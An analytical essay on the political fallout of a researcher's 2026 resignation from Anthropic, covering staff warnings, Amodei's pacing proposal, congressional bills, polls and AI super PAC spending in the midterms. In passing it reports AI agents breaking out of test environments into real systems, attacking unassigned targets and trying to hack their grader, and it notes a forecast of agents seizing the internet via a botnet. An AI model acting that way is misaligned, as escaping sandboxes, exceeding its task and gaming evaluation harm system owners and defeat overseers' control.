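On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic and explained why in seven posts on X. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns general abilities from large amounts of data. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote. He accused both of "gambling with our lives" by racing to build a superintelligence that could improve itself.

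Stanciuc (2026) points out in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Coxon thought the companies' safety work was inadequate for the pressure they were under, but did not call it fake. He said researchers could see the danger but carried on because they expected a competitor to move faster if they stopped, and he did not think private companies should make that decision alone. He also wrote that many of those developing AI sincerely think it "could kill us all by the end of the decade", and that executives tone this down when talking to the press.

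Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on making AI systems do what people intend, replied "Jacob is correct" within an hour and a half, judging by the times on the posts collected in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026). He put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10 per cent, and added that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence and was not clearly on track to have one. His colleague Samuel Marks wrote that extinction could happen "in the next few years". Anna Wang, also at Anthropic, called Coxon's view common among her peers. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI said he did not know how likely extinction was, but found the pace of development "frankly terrifying".

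These replies are good evidence for what Coxon said about his colleagues' beliefs. They are weaker evidence about the danger, because Hubinger's 10 per cent is a personal estimate and he did not explain in the post how he reached it.

The replies also made Coxon's short time at Anthropic matter less. *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) puts it at four months. *The Men Who Will Destroy Humanity* (Osterhout, 2026) quotes a reply in which the political scientist Ian Bremmer mocked Coxon for reaching such a firm conclusion "after six weeks on the job". Someone so new might well misjudge a company, but Hubinger was much better placed to know whether Anthropic had a plan.

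### Why so many people saw it

By 13 September Coxon's first post had 169 million views. Jan Leike's post about resigning from OpenAI in May 2024, which made a similar complaint about safety, had reached 6 million, and Mrinank Sharma's about resigning from Anthropic in February 2026 had reached about 1 million. In *I Agree With Jacob*, the software blogger paddo (2026) attributes the difference to the replies, because senior staff had kept quiet after the earlier resignations.

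That is plausible, since Hubinger's reply alone had 40 million views by 10 September. But it may have spread so far because Coxon's post was already spreading. Much else had also changed since Leike left, giving editors who might have ignored a resignation in February several reasons to cover this one. That summer, OpenAI and Anthropic had announced, about a week apart, that their models had broken out of test environments and into real computer systems. Both companies were also preparing to sell shares to the public, according to *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026), an Associated Press report published by MPR News.

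Coxon had also prepared the launch. The Wall Street Journal published an exclusive 18 minutes before his first post, and three accounts that follow AI policy shared the thread within 15 minutes. paddo sees this as an ordinary press embargo, which seems right. The preparation doesn't make the warning less sincere, but the view count partly reflects good publicity.

The Associated Press wrote that the posts had reached more than 100 million people overnight. X counts views, and one person can view a post several times, so the number of people was probably lower. Still, very few warnings about AI are likely to have had a larger audience. By the evening of 9 September, Coxon was explaining himself to Anderson Cooper on CNN, and Geoffrey Hinton was telling the BBC that a 10 per cent chance of extinction was a reasonable estimate.

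### Amodei's call to slow down

On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay calling on the industry to improve AI models more slowly. The next day he told CNN, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him."

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gives two reasons for wanting to slow down. The first is that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The second is his alarm at the attack on Hugging Face, in which OpenAI's agents attacked targets nobody had assigned them and tried to hack the system grading them. He worried that in 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Few of the September warnings were so specific, but he wrote only that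 the agents "could be capable" of this, so the forecast will be hard to prove wrong even if no such attack happens by September 2027.

His plan has three steps:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators the kind of access its own employees have, much as banking supervisors sometimes work inside banks. Anthropic committed itself to this immediately.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of progress. They would need government help, because some forms of coordination between competitors are legally difficult.
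3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify that both sides are complying.

Amodei still thinks the 2023 proposal for a pause "made little sense" at the time, because researchers could not have learned much about controlling stronger models from the weak ones that existed then. He thinks an extra year or two would now be well spent.

Amodei agreed with Coxon less than the CNN interview suggests. Coxon had written that the situation might require a temporary ban on improving models' capabilities. Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress", though anyone who heard only the interview could easily have thought he supported a ban. He also asked governments to require outside evaluators at his competitors, so paddo is too harsh in concluding that Amodei agreed with Coxon about the problem but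 proposed the opposite response.

Karpf (2026) reports in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Sam Altman and Elon Musk responded favourably to the essay. Karpf agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but objects to letting the industry police itself, especially when the proposal comes from the company that is winning. Amodei promised that coordinated pacing would give developers time "without sacrificing commercial advantage". That promise makes the plan easier for companies to accept, but it also makes his motives harder to judge.

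### What the sceptics answered

Capability sceptics mostly attacked the claim about extinction. Hamiel (2026), in *Human Extinction and the AI Psychosis Factory*, called it "absolutely preposterous" and recommended a rebuttal by Gary Marcus. A more careful objection came from Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, who uses a standard formula for risk:

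risk = hazard × exposure × vulnerability

Exposure is the value of what could be lost, and vulnerability is how badly the hazard would affect it. For extinction, the exposure is enormous because it includes everyone alive and all later generations. Benthall complains that nobody had said precisely what the hazard was, because "AI" covers too many different things. He considers more mundane harms far more likely.

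This is a fair criticism of Coxon's and Hubinger's posts, which give a terrible outcome and a rough date but do not explain how the outcome would come about. It applies less well to Amodei's essay, published two days after Benthall wrote. Amodei names a hazard (a swarm of hacking agents), an exposure (computers connected to the internet) and an amount of damage. But his example involves expensive damage rather than extinction, so it doesn't fill the gap Benthall identified.

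Critics focused on present harms, such as Lennard, called the warnings a distraction from what AI companies were already doing. In the Fortune article *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims that AI could kill us all*, Forlini (2026) complained that Coxon had failed to explain what people should do. Coxon had mentioned a temporary ban, but most of his millions of readers had no power to impose one.

### How members of Congress responded

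Within three days dozens of members of Congress had called for urgent action, most of them Democrats but a handful of them Republicans. They wanted very different things:

| Proposal | Who supported it |
|---|---|
| A special session of Congress on AI | Anna Paulina Luna, Republican |
| A select committee on AI with members from both parties | Ruben Gallego and, privately, Ted Lieu, both Democrats |
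| A "kill switch" that lets a person shut down any AI system | Lieu, with Republican support |
| A pause on advanced AI and a ban on superintelligence | Bernie Sanders, independent, and Greg Casar, Democrat |
| "Deliberate, thoughtful, and prudent policymaking" | Nathaniel Moran, Republican |

Solender describes lawmakers as being at the "concepts of a plan" stage, though some were drawing on plans they had already made. According to paddo, Sanders had been drafting his bill before Coxon resigned. In *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*, Bullis (2026) reported that members had introduced dozens of AI bills in the two chambers by 14 September. The warnings gave members a reason to discuss these ideas but did not lead them to agree on one.

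Republican leaders, who controlled both chambers, showed little urgency. The Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, planned a vote on a narrow bill about data centres and gave no sign of a wider effort. The House was due to meet on only four more days before the November elections. Eleven AI bills had cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor, according to Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*. Congress could hardly have passed a major law in four days even if its members were convinced of the need for one, so its failure to do so that month is weak evidence of what they believed. The leadership's priorities are clearer from its choice to use one of those days for a data-centre bill.

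Several Republican senators thought the companies were acting out of self-interest. Ted Cruz, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, had called Coxon's thread "scary as hell". Two weeks later he told Raw Story (*'I'm not buying it'*, 2026) that he saw "rent-seeking by giant companies" that wanted the government to protect them from new competitors. Rick Scott said that when he was governor of Florida, businesses often asked him for regulation to avoid competition. Ted Budd wondered whether the companies were "generating their own demand for future security products".

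Cruz's two views are consistent, since a danger can be real and still be useful to a large company. But the senators' suspicion fits Amodei much better than Coxon, who had left the industry and, according to Solender, given up his equity. The senators could also be suspicious and still see a need for safety. Budd opposed slowing down because China would not, but wanted companies to direct their engineering towards safety.

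Some Democrats were unconvinced too. The senior Democrat on one committee, speaking anonymously, said of Coxon, "I think he's wrong", and added that people who make such extreme predictions usually undermine their own credibility. This is rare direct evidence of how a warning affects a lawmaker's opinion of the speaker, but it is only one person's view, and ControlAI's record with British politicians shows that others react differently. The same Democrat supported a select committee on AI because it would spare the member's own staff from having to learn the subject. A lawmaker can therefore support action on AI without believing the warning.

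The approaching midterm elections partly explain the difference between the parties. Democrats were campaigning to take control of Congress and could blame Republicans for the lack of legislation. Joe Morelle said Republicans "should be ashamed", and Greg Landsman accused Johnson of not caring. According to YouGov's surveys, liberal voters had also become more worried about extinction than conservative voters, so Democrats had more to gain from sounding alarmed.

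Republicans did not stay uniformly opposed after the first week. Hashim and Irwin (2026) report in *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* that by 9 October Brett Guthrie, the Republican chair of the House committee on energy and commerce, had endorsed a kill switch for models that "go rogue". John Thune, the Republican leader in the Senate, was reportedly working on a bill with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar, though they seemed a long way from a deal.

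### The polls that followed

CBS News published a poll on 18 September, and Quinnipiac University published another on 30 September. The CBS poll found that most Americans worried about AI models acting on their own to harm people. Because it was a single survey taken after the warnings, it cannot show whether that worry was new.

In Quinnipiac's poll, 73 per cent were concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival", with 38 per cent very concerned and 35 per cent somewhat concerned. Without an earlier figure for comparison, the result does not measure the effect of Coxon's post.

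Quinnipiac published an earlier figure for comparison with only one of its results. In September, 53 per cent of Americans thought AI would do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, little changed from March. The incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic and the staff warnings all came between the two polls, and together they did not noticeably change this opinion. This is an imperfect test of their effect, since somebody could start to fear extinction and still find AI useful every day.

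In October 2025, almost a year before the warnings, 53 per cent of Americans in a Yahoo/YouGov poll already thought AI was likely to destroy humanity. The 20-point gap between that figure and Quinnipiac's 73 per cent is not evidence of a rise, because YouGov asked what people thought was likely and Quinnipiac asked what concerned them. Coxon's audience included many people who already agreed with him, which left less room for him to change minds.

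Quinnipiac also asked which of two dangers concerned people more. After three weeks of news about AI escaping control, 52 per cent chose people using AI to harm humanity, and 33 per cent chose AI agents doing harm on their own. Coxon and Amodei had both put more emphasis on the danger from AI itself.

On policy, 86 per cent supported making companies meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development". The question's wording included that drawback but not China or lost jobs. When Quinnipiac offered four options for the pace of development, 47 per cent chose slowing down and 30 per cent chose stopping powerful systems until somebody could evaluate their safety. Amodei was therefore asking for something popular, but he was not a popular advocate for it, since 45 per cent had no trust at all in the leaders of AI companies.

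Pew last asked its long-running question about concern and excitement in June 2026. The next results will allow a better before-and-after comparison, but they won't separate the effect of Coxon's post from that of other events in between.

### The White House accord

On 29 September, three weeks after the resignation and before Congress had acted, President Trump and six technology companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* lists the companies as Google, Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and the chip designer Nvidia, and reports that the White House was considering whether to make the commitments binding. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, was more critical, summarising the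 terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

On the same day, Trump ordered federal agencies to call AI "Super Intelligence" in official documents (Compton, 2026, *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*). Coxon had used "superintelligence" for the future systems he feared, which Sanders wanted to ban. Under the order's terminology, a ban on superintelligence could sound like a ban on all AI. Advocates may have to define the word each time they use it, and pollsters will need to check what respondents think it means.

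By early December the accord had begun to look less voluntary. The White House's Super Intelligence Force, a task force set up in October under the Director of National Intelligence, told developers of frontier models to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December. This instruction came closer to what advocates had asked for than anything Congress had done.

The staff warnings may have contributed, since the accord and Amodei's plan both involve outside scrutiny. But the administration had restricted foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models in June, and it already had a voluntary framework for reviewing models in August. It had also spent the summer dealing with models that broke into other companies' systems, so officials might have gathered the same executives at the White House even if Coxon had kept his job.

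### Three bills, none of them law

Three major bills on frontier AI were before Congress or in circulation by 4 December. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up official evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). None would override stronger state laws.

| Bill | First public version | What sets it apart | Position on 4 December |
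|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Draft in June, introduced on 23 July | No binding federal safety standards | Revised by Lori Trahan; not law |
| MONITOR Act | Early December | Developers need approval before releasing an advanced model | Introduced by Senator Adam Schiff; not law |
| SAFE AI Act | Early December | Government evaluators inside companies, liability for unintended actions, possible limits on the speed of progress | Discussion draft; not law |

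The September warnings did not prompt the FRONTIER Act, which predates them. Roll Call described the draft by Trahan and Jay Obernolte on 4 June. The version that Obernolte introduced in July already required large developers to undergo independent audits, report incidents and assess catastrophic risks, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

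Trahan's November revision preserved stricter state laws and added a category of catastrophic risk from AI that improves itself, according to *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

The new category matches what Coxon and Amodei had warned about. It also matches newer findings that Anthropic and OpenAI had each published that autumn about how much AI was speeding up their own research. The change on state laws is easier to explain, because Democrats had just won the House and Trahan no longer needed to give Republicans preemption in exchange for their votes.

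Schiff's MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act, by Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and the Republican Celeste Maloy, became public only after the warnings. The warnings may have influenced the bills, but the timing does not establish this, since work on a bill can begin months before anyone outside the office sees it. Hashim and colleagues read Schiff's licensing system as in effect turning the Trump administration's existing practice into law, so he may have taken the idea from that practice.

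The SAFE AI Act is the most likely of the three bills to show the influence of company staff. Its provisions for evaluators inside companies and limits on the pace of progress resemble Amodei's plan, although he proposed independent evaluators and the bill would use the government's own. Coxon's influence on even this bill is uncertain. In July, well before he resigned, more than a thousand employees of AI companies had asked for ways to slow development. The temporary ban he suggested is not among the main provisions of any of the three bills.

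In October Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, argued that it might make it legally harder to stop the release of a dangerous model, and thought it put the company's business interests ahead of its stated fears. The draft is better evidence of whether Amodei was honest in September than another interview would be, because it shows what his company asked for when it thought only lawmakers were reading.

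A month later, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposing federal legislation that would include risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators inside companies, limits on the pace of progress, and "speed limits" to prevent AI from completely taking over its own development. He still called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". The stronger proposal may have been a response to criticism of the leaked draft, or to Anthropic's own evidence that AI research was accelerating. Amodei also reported that outside evaluators had started work at Anthropic, so the company had begun to fulfil the only promise it could keep without others.

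The bills would take effect slowly compared with the dangers their supporters describe. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would start 18 months after it became law. If Congress passed it in January 2027, they would begin in the summer of 2028, almost a year after the period in which Amodei feared a swarm of agents could take over the internet.

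## Money, organisation and the 2026 midterm elections

A company that fails to persuade a legislator can still help elect a different one. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that AI super PACs spent $79 million on races for 68 House and Senate seats in the 2026 elections. A super PAC is a US political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates. Its advertisements can influence viewers who have never heard of its donors.

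The largest AI network, Leading the Future, copied its strategy from the cryptocurrency industry. In 2024 crypto's main super PAC, Fairshake, spent $40 million against Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio, who lost. According to The Argument, defeats like his probably made many other candidates hesitate to propose rules on crypto. If so, a super PAC can influence dozens of politicians by making an example of one, without changing anybody's mind about the technology.

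### Who pays

Leading the Future launched in August 2025 to oppose "policies that stifle innovation" and the people who support them, according to Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026). It wants a single federal framework that overrides stricter state laws. The group has raised $80.8 million, according to Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, which draws on official filings. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, together gave $25 million.

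In April, the network had claimed that it and its affiliates had raised a much larger total, over $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). Outsiders can't check the figure because one affiliate, Build American AI, is a nonprofit that does not have to name its donors.

Public First started a few months later to oppose Leading the Future and campaign for stronger safeguards. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First's parent nonprofit, Public First Action. By the end of June, the nonprofit said it had raised $80 million, with nothing further from Anthropic, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). Citation Needed's *Public First* shows that Dario Amodei gave $1 million to the network's super PACs and five Anthropic employees gave another $2.2 million.

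| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | One light federal framework that overrides state laws | Stronger AI safeguards |
| Largest known donors | Andreessen, Horowitz and the Brockmans | Anthropic and its staff |
| Spent on candidates | $37.6 million | About $26.4 million |
| Largest single target | $8.2 million against Alex Bores | $15.0 million for Alex Bores |
| Affiliate with undisclosed donors | Build American AI | Public First Action |

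Anthropic stipulated that nobody could use its $20 million to influence federal elections. But by the end of September, Public First Action had passed about $23 million to the network's Democratic and Republican super PACs, according to donor lists in Transformer's *Jobs and Democracy PAC* and *Defending Our Values PAC*. If the nonprofit kept to Anthropic's condition, all of that money came from other donors, whose identities are not public. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* made the same calculation earlier in the year, when the sum was at least $5.5 million.

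Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) relays a report by The Intercept that the Leading the Future network routed over $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations. A watchdog alleges that this broke federal disclosure rules. The network did not respond to The Intercept's request for comment.

### Staff, lobbyists and meetings

Donors can also pay for people who work inside government. In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work, was paying for fellows who advised congressional offices and federal agencies on AI. It paid through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that places the fellows. Open Philanthropy's main donors are the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. It has close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and counts preventing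 AI catastrophe among its priorities. Critics feared that the fellows would steer Congress away from present harms and towards rules that suited the leading AI companies. Defenders of such programmes reply that Congress has too few technical staff and that fellows take instructions from the office where they work.

Two months later Politico reported that Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and other companies were helping to pay for a different group of AI fellows in the Senate, through the American Association for the Advancement of Science. Anyone who thinks fellows' advice follows their donors' interests has reason to distrust both groups. Neither report showed that a fellow had changed a bill, though fellows who draft hearing questions may well affect what senators notice.

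Companies also employ lobbyists directly. OpenAI's disclosed spending on federal lobbying rose from $260,000 in 2023 to $1.76 million in 2024. Those figures are small compared with the super PACs' budgets, but lobbyists can discuss individual clauses with the people drafting them.

Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, counted 97 meetings on AI that senior European Commission officials held in 2023, while the EU was negotiating its AI Act. Industry and trade associations had 84 of them, civil society groups had 12 and academics had one. The industry did not get everything it wanted, since EU negotiators still agreed on binding rules for general-purpose models that December. But the meetings may have helped companies in less visible ways that a count can't measure, such as the wording of exceptions.

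Safety advocates can get access too, as ControlAI did with more than 150 British parliamentarians. Most were backbenchers and peers, who can ask a minister for a new law but can't put one through Parliament themselves.

### How funding becomes an attack on credibility

Opponents can use a donor's reputation against a candidate. Alex Bores, a New York Assembly member and a sponsor of the state's RAISE Act, ran for Congress in 2026. According to News Times (2026), advertisements from Leading the Future's side reminded voters of his link to Sam Bankman-Fried, the convicted crypto fraudster, whose super PAC had spent $100,000 to support Bores in 2022. One advertisement included the question, "Is that really who should be shaping AI safety for our kids?"

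The advertisement attacked his honesty but did not criticise his bill. It warned voters about a candidate with billionaire support, and viewers could not easily have known that billionaires were also paying for the advertisement.

In 2025, OpenAI also put its nonprofit critics under suspicion by using subpoenas to ask whether Elon Musk was backing them. Encode's Nathan Calvin answered that the group had no communications with Musk, and saw the subpoena as an attempt to intimidate it during the fight over SB 53. Even a group with nothing to hide has to spend money on lawyers, and donors who value their privacy may hesitate to support it.

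Some donors to AI risk campaigns are anonymous, which makes attacks like Andreessen's complaint about "unaccountable dark money" easier to make. His side also takes undisclosed money, but secrecy could hurt safety advocates more because many of them ask AI companies to be transparent.

Knowing who pays for a claim gives a listener a reason to check it, but doesn't show that it is false. The same applies to executives' warnings that may serve their companies. Donors also tend to choose people who already agree with them. Public First's Republican arm spent about $1 million supporting Celeste Maloy, who later helped write the SAFE AI Act. The money may have encouraged her, or Public First may have picked her because she was already interested in the issue.

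### The Bores race

The most expensive contest between the two networks was the Democratic primary for New York's 12th congressional district in June 2026. Leading the Future spent $8.2 million against Bores. Public First and other safety groups spent $19 million supporting him, according to Fortune (2026). Micah Lasher won with 39 per cent of the vote and Bores came second.

Neither network got what it wanted. Bores lost even though he had more than twice as much AI money behind him as against him, and Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety, then pledged to pursue the same AI regulation. Adam Kovacevich of the Chamber of Progress, the industry association that opposed SB 53, told Fortune that Public First had wanted to say it had elected "a vocal AI regulation champion".

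Calvin thinks the attacks backfired. In Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026), he says the backlash lifted Bores to within a few thousand votes of winning. Leading the Future did not celebrate the result, which he takes as a sign that it knew it had not caused the defeat. Bores himself said the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI". Both men have an obvious reason to see the loss this way. Nobody knows how Bores would have done without the advertisements, so they may have caused his defeat, helped him or made no difference.

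Legislators elsewhere could conclude either that sponsoring an AI bill hurts a candidate or that it helps. Bores's sponsorship of one drew millions of dollars in attack advertisements against him, but it also brought him more support than most House candidates receive. In Utah, the Republican Doug Fiefia won a race for the state Senate after the White House had pressed him to drop an AI transparency bill.

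Leading the Future spent more cautiously after June. It still had $31.5 million at the end of that month (Axios, *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms*, 2026), but it spent only about $10 million on the general election, mostly on safe seats. Shortly before the vote, Sledge calculated in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026) that 5 per cent of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Campaign finance and industry observers told Sledge that the networks had realised how unpopular AI had become. In October, Sam Altman said AI money in politics was clearly not working.

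### Nine losses in twelve races

Democrats won control of Congress on 3 November. The next morning Molly White, a writer who tracks political spending by the crypto and AI industries, published the first widely quoted count of their super PACs' results. *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) reports that the super PACs had lost nine of the twelve competitive races called by then. They had spent $74.7 million on the losing side of those races and $28.3 million on the winning side.

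Nearly all the losing money came from crypto, so this result is not much of a verdict on AI. White's notes on the nine races make it possible to separate crypto money from AI money.

| Race | AI money on the losing side | Crypto money on the losing side |
|---|---|---|
| Ohio Senate | None listed | Over $64 million |
| South Carolina Senate | Nearly $4.1 million | None listed |
| Wisconsin 1st district | None listed | $1.9 million |
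| Michigan Senate | Just over $1 million | $810,000 |
| Iowa Senate | $171,000 | $700,000 |
| Texas Senate | None listed | $1.4 million |
| Maine Senate | $810,000 | None listed |
| Alabama 2nd district | $960,000 | Over $200,000 |
| Kansas Senate | $81,000 | None listed |
| Total | About $7 million | About $69 million |

The two totals add up to slightly more than White's $74.7 million, perhaps because her notes include some money from the primaries. AI groups spent less than a tenth of the money that went to the losing side. Most of the rest was the $64 million that crypto groups spent in Ohio against Brown, who won his return to the Senate.

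Some of the AI money came from supporters of regulation. Public First spent the $960,000 in Alabama to help a Republican win his primary. In North Carolina's 1st district, Leading the Future had supported the Republican Laurie Buckhout in her primary, and the Guardrails Alliance, which wants stronger rules, then spent $612,000 against her. She lost, so White classes that race as mixed. In Colorado's 8th district, Public First was on the winning side.

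Leading the Future's clearest defeat was in South Carolina, where Republican senator Darline Graham lost to Democrat Annie Andrews. Later filings raise the network's spending on Graham to $5.2 million, the most it spent on any candidate it supported.

White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, gave a fuller count on 13 November. Crypto had spent $170 million of the $250 million total, so AI had spent about $80 million, which matches Stan's figure. By then, Fairshake had lost a third competitive general election race, in Michigan's 4th district, which had been too close to call on the first morning. About half of the $154.5 million Fairshake spent had supported candidates who lost.

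### "Most of our candidates won"

The super PAC Fairshake said it had backed the winner in 86 of 93 races, or about 92 per cent. The AI networks had similar records in the primaries. According to CNBC, 25 of the 28 candidates supported by Leading the Future had won, one had lost and two were still awaiting their elections. Public First had backed candidates in 11 races and lost only the one in which it supported Bores.

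White's breakdown of Fairshake's races shows how a network can win 92 per cent of its races and still waste half its money. She counts a race as competitive if the Cook Political Report, which rates American elections, classed it as a toss-up or as only leaning towards one party.

| Type of race | Fairshake's wins | Races | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its candidate was a clear or likely favourite | 74 | 74 | 100 per cent |
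| Competitive | 10 | 18 | 56 per cent |
| Both | 84 | 92 | 91 per cent |

Fairshake won 10 of the 18 competitive races, about what tossing a coin would give. If it had lost all 18, its overall win rate would still have been 80 per cent (74 of 92). A network can raise its win rate by giving small sums to more candidates who are certain to win.

Nobody has published the same breakdown for the AI networks. Even without one, their results can't show which position on AI voters preferred, because Leading the Future and Public First take opposite positions and both won nearly every primary they entered.

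Money spent on safe seats may still buy influence. White thinks the super PACs support near-certain winners partly to buy or reward loyalty, and a representative who owes a network a favour may give it access regardless of what voters wanted. Leading the Future spent nearly $1 million supporting Joe Morelle, a New York Democrat. He still attacked Republicans in September over the lack of AI legislation, so the spending evidently did not stop him from speaking out. His vote on preemption will be a better test of whether it influenced him.

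### Three other explanations

The national swing to the Democrats explains much of the result. Leading the Future spent $18.8 million supporting Republicans and $10.6 million supporting Democrats, so a poor Republican result was bound to hurt the network's record. Billionaires who spent outside the two AI networks also did badly. *‘This might just be the biggest defeat for big money in politics’* (Gioino, 2026) reports that Elon Musk's preferred candidate lost in Texas and that Vivek Ramaswamy and Rick Jackson lost their own races.

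Stan cites a Fortune tally of the closest races, in which most Republicans backed by either Public First or Leading the Future lost. If voters had mainly been punishing opposition to AI rules, Republicans backed by Public First should have done better than those backed by Leading the Future. There were too few races to settle the matter, but the results suggest that the candidates' party mattered more than who funded them.

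Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) argues that AI mattered. The magazine had rated every member of Congress from 1 (AI sceptic) to 5 (AI booster), and 13 of the 15 House Republicans who had lost by publication were boosters. That would be good evidence if boosters were much rarer among Republicans who kept their seats. But if nearly nine in ten Republicans in marginal seats were boosters, a swing against the party would produce the same figure on its own.

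Anger over data centres is a stronger explanation than a general backlash against AI. *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) reports that voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centres on the same day, and all but one went against the industry. Ohio had 21 of the measures. Granville and Piqua banned all data centres, while Defiance and Sunbury banned only those using more than 25 megawatts.

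These votes are better evidence of opinion on data centres than the congressional results, because people were voting on that issue alone and not on a candidate with a party and many other positions. The communities were not typical, though, because a town usually holds such a vote after somebody there has objected to a project. An October poll also found opposition across a whole state, with 71 per cent of Ohioans in favour of temporarily banning new data centres.

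Democratic campaigns and their allies spent $140 million on advertisements against data centres, far more than AI super PACs spent in total. Andrews called her opponent "Data Center Darline". In Texas, the Democrat James Talarico won a Senate seat after promising to end a sales tax exemption for data centres that may cost the state $3.3 billion (Ruddock, 2026, *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost*). *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) credits anger over data centres with helping Democrats in important races. But most campaign arguments were about electricity bills, water and tax breaks, and a voter could agree with all of them while thinking AI is harmless.

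Finally, many voters could not accept or reject the super PACs' views on AI because they never heard them. Curi (2026) found in *Three questions that will define AI's political power* that the two main networks' television and digital advertisements largely avoided the subject. The networks may have left AI out because they doubted it would win votes. That would suggest that even people who spend millions on AI policy did not expect voters to choose a candidate because of it.

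### Did anyone vote on catastrophic risk?

The 2026 midterms gave voters few chances to express a view on AI risk. Newsweek rated the average Republican and the average Democrat in Congress similarly on AI safety, and far apart only on data centres, so a voter who worried about losing control of AI had little reason to prefer either party. In New York's 12th district, the two leading candidates wanted much the same AI rules.

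Abdul El-Sayed's victory in Michigan, a state either party can win, comes closest to a test. He called AI the most important issue of his Senate campaign and wanted a new federal agency to regulate it and a ban on superintelligence. His position at least did not make him unelectable, which many advisers might have feared in 2023. But he also tied AI to jobs and the cost of living, ran as a Democrat in a very good year for the party, and faced an opponent who had support from Musk. Researchers could ask Michigan voters whether they had heard about the proposed ban and whether it made them more or less likely to support him.
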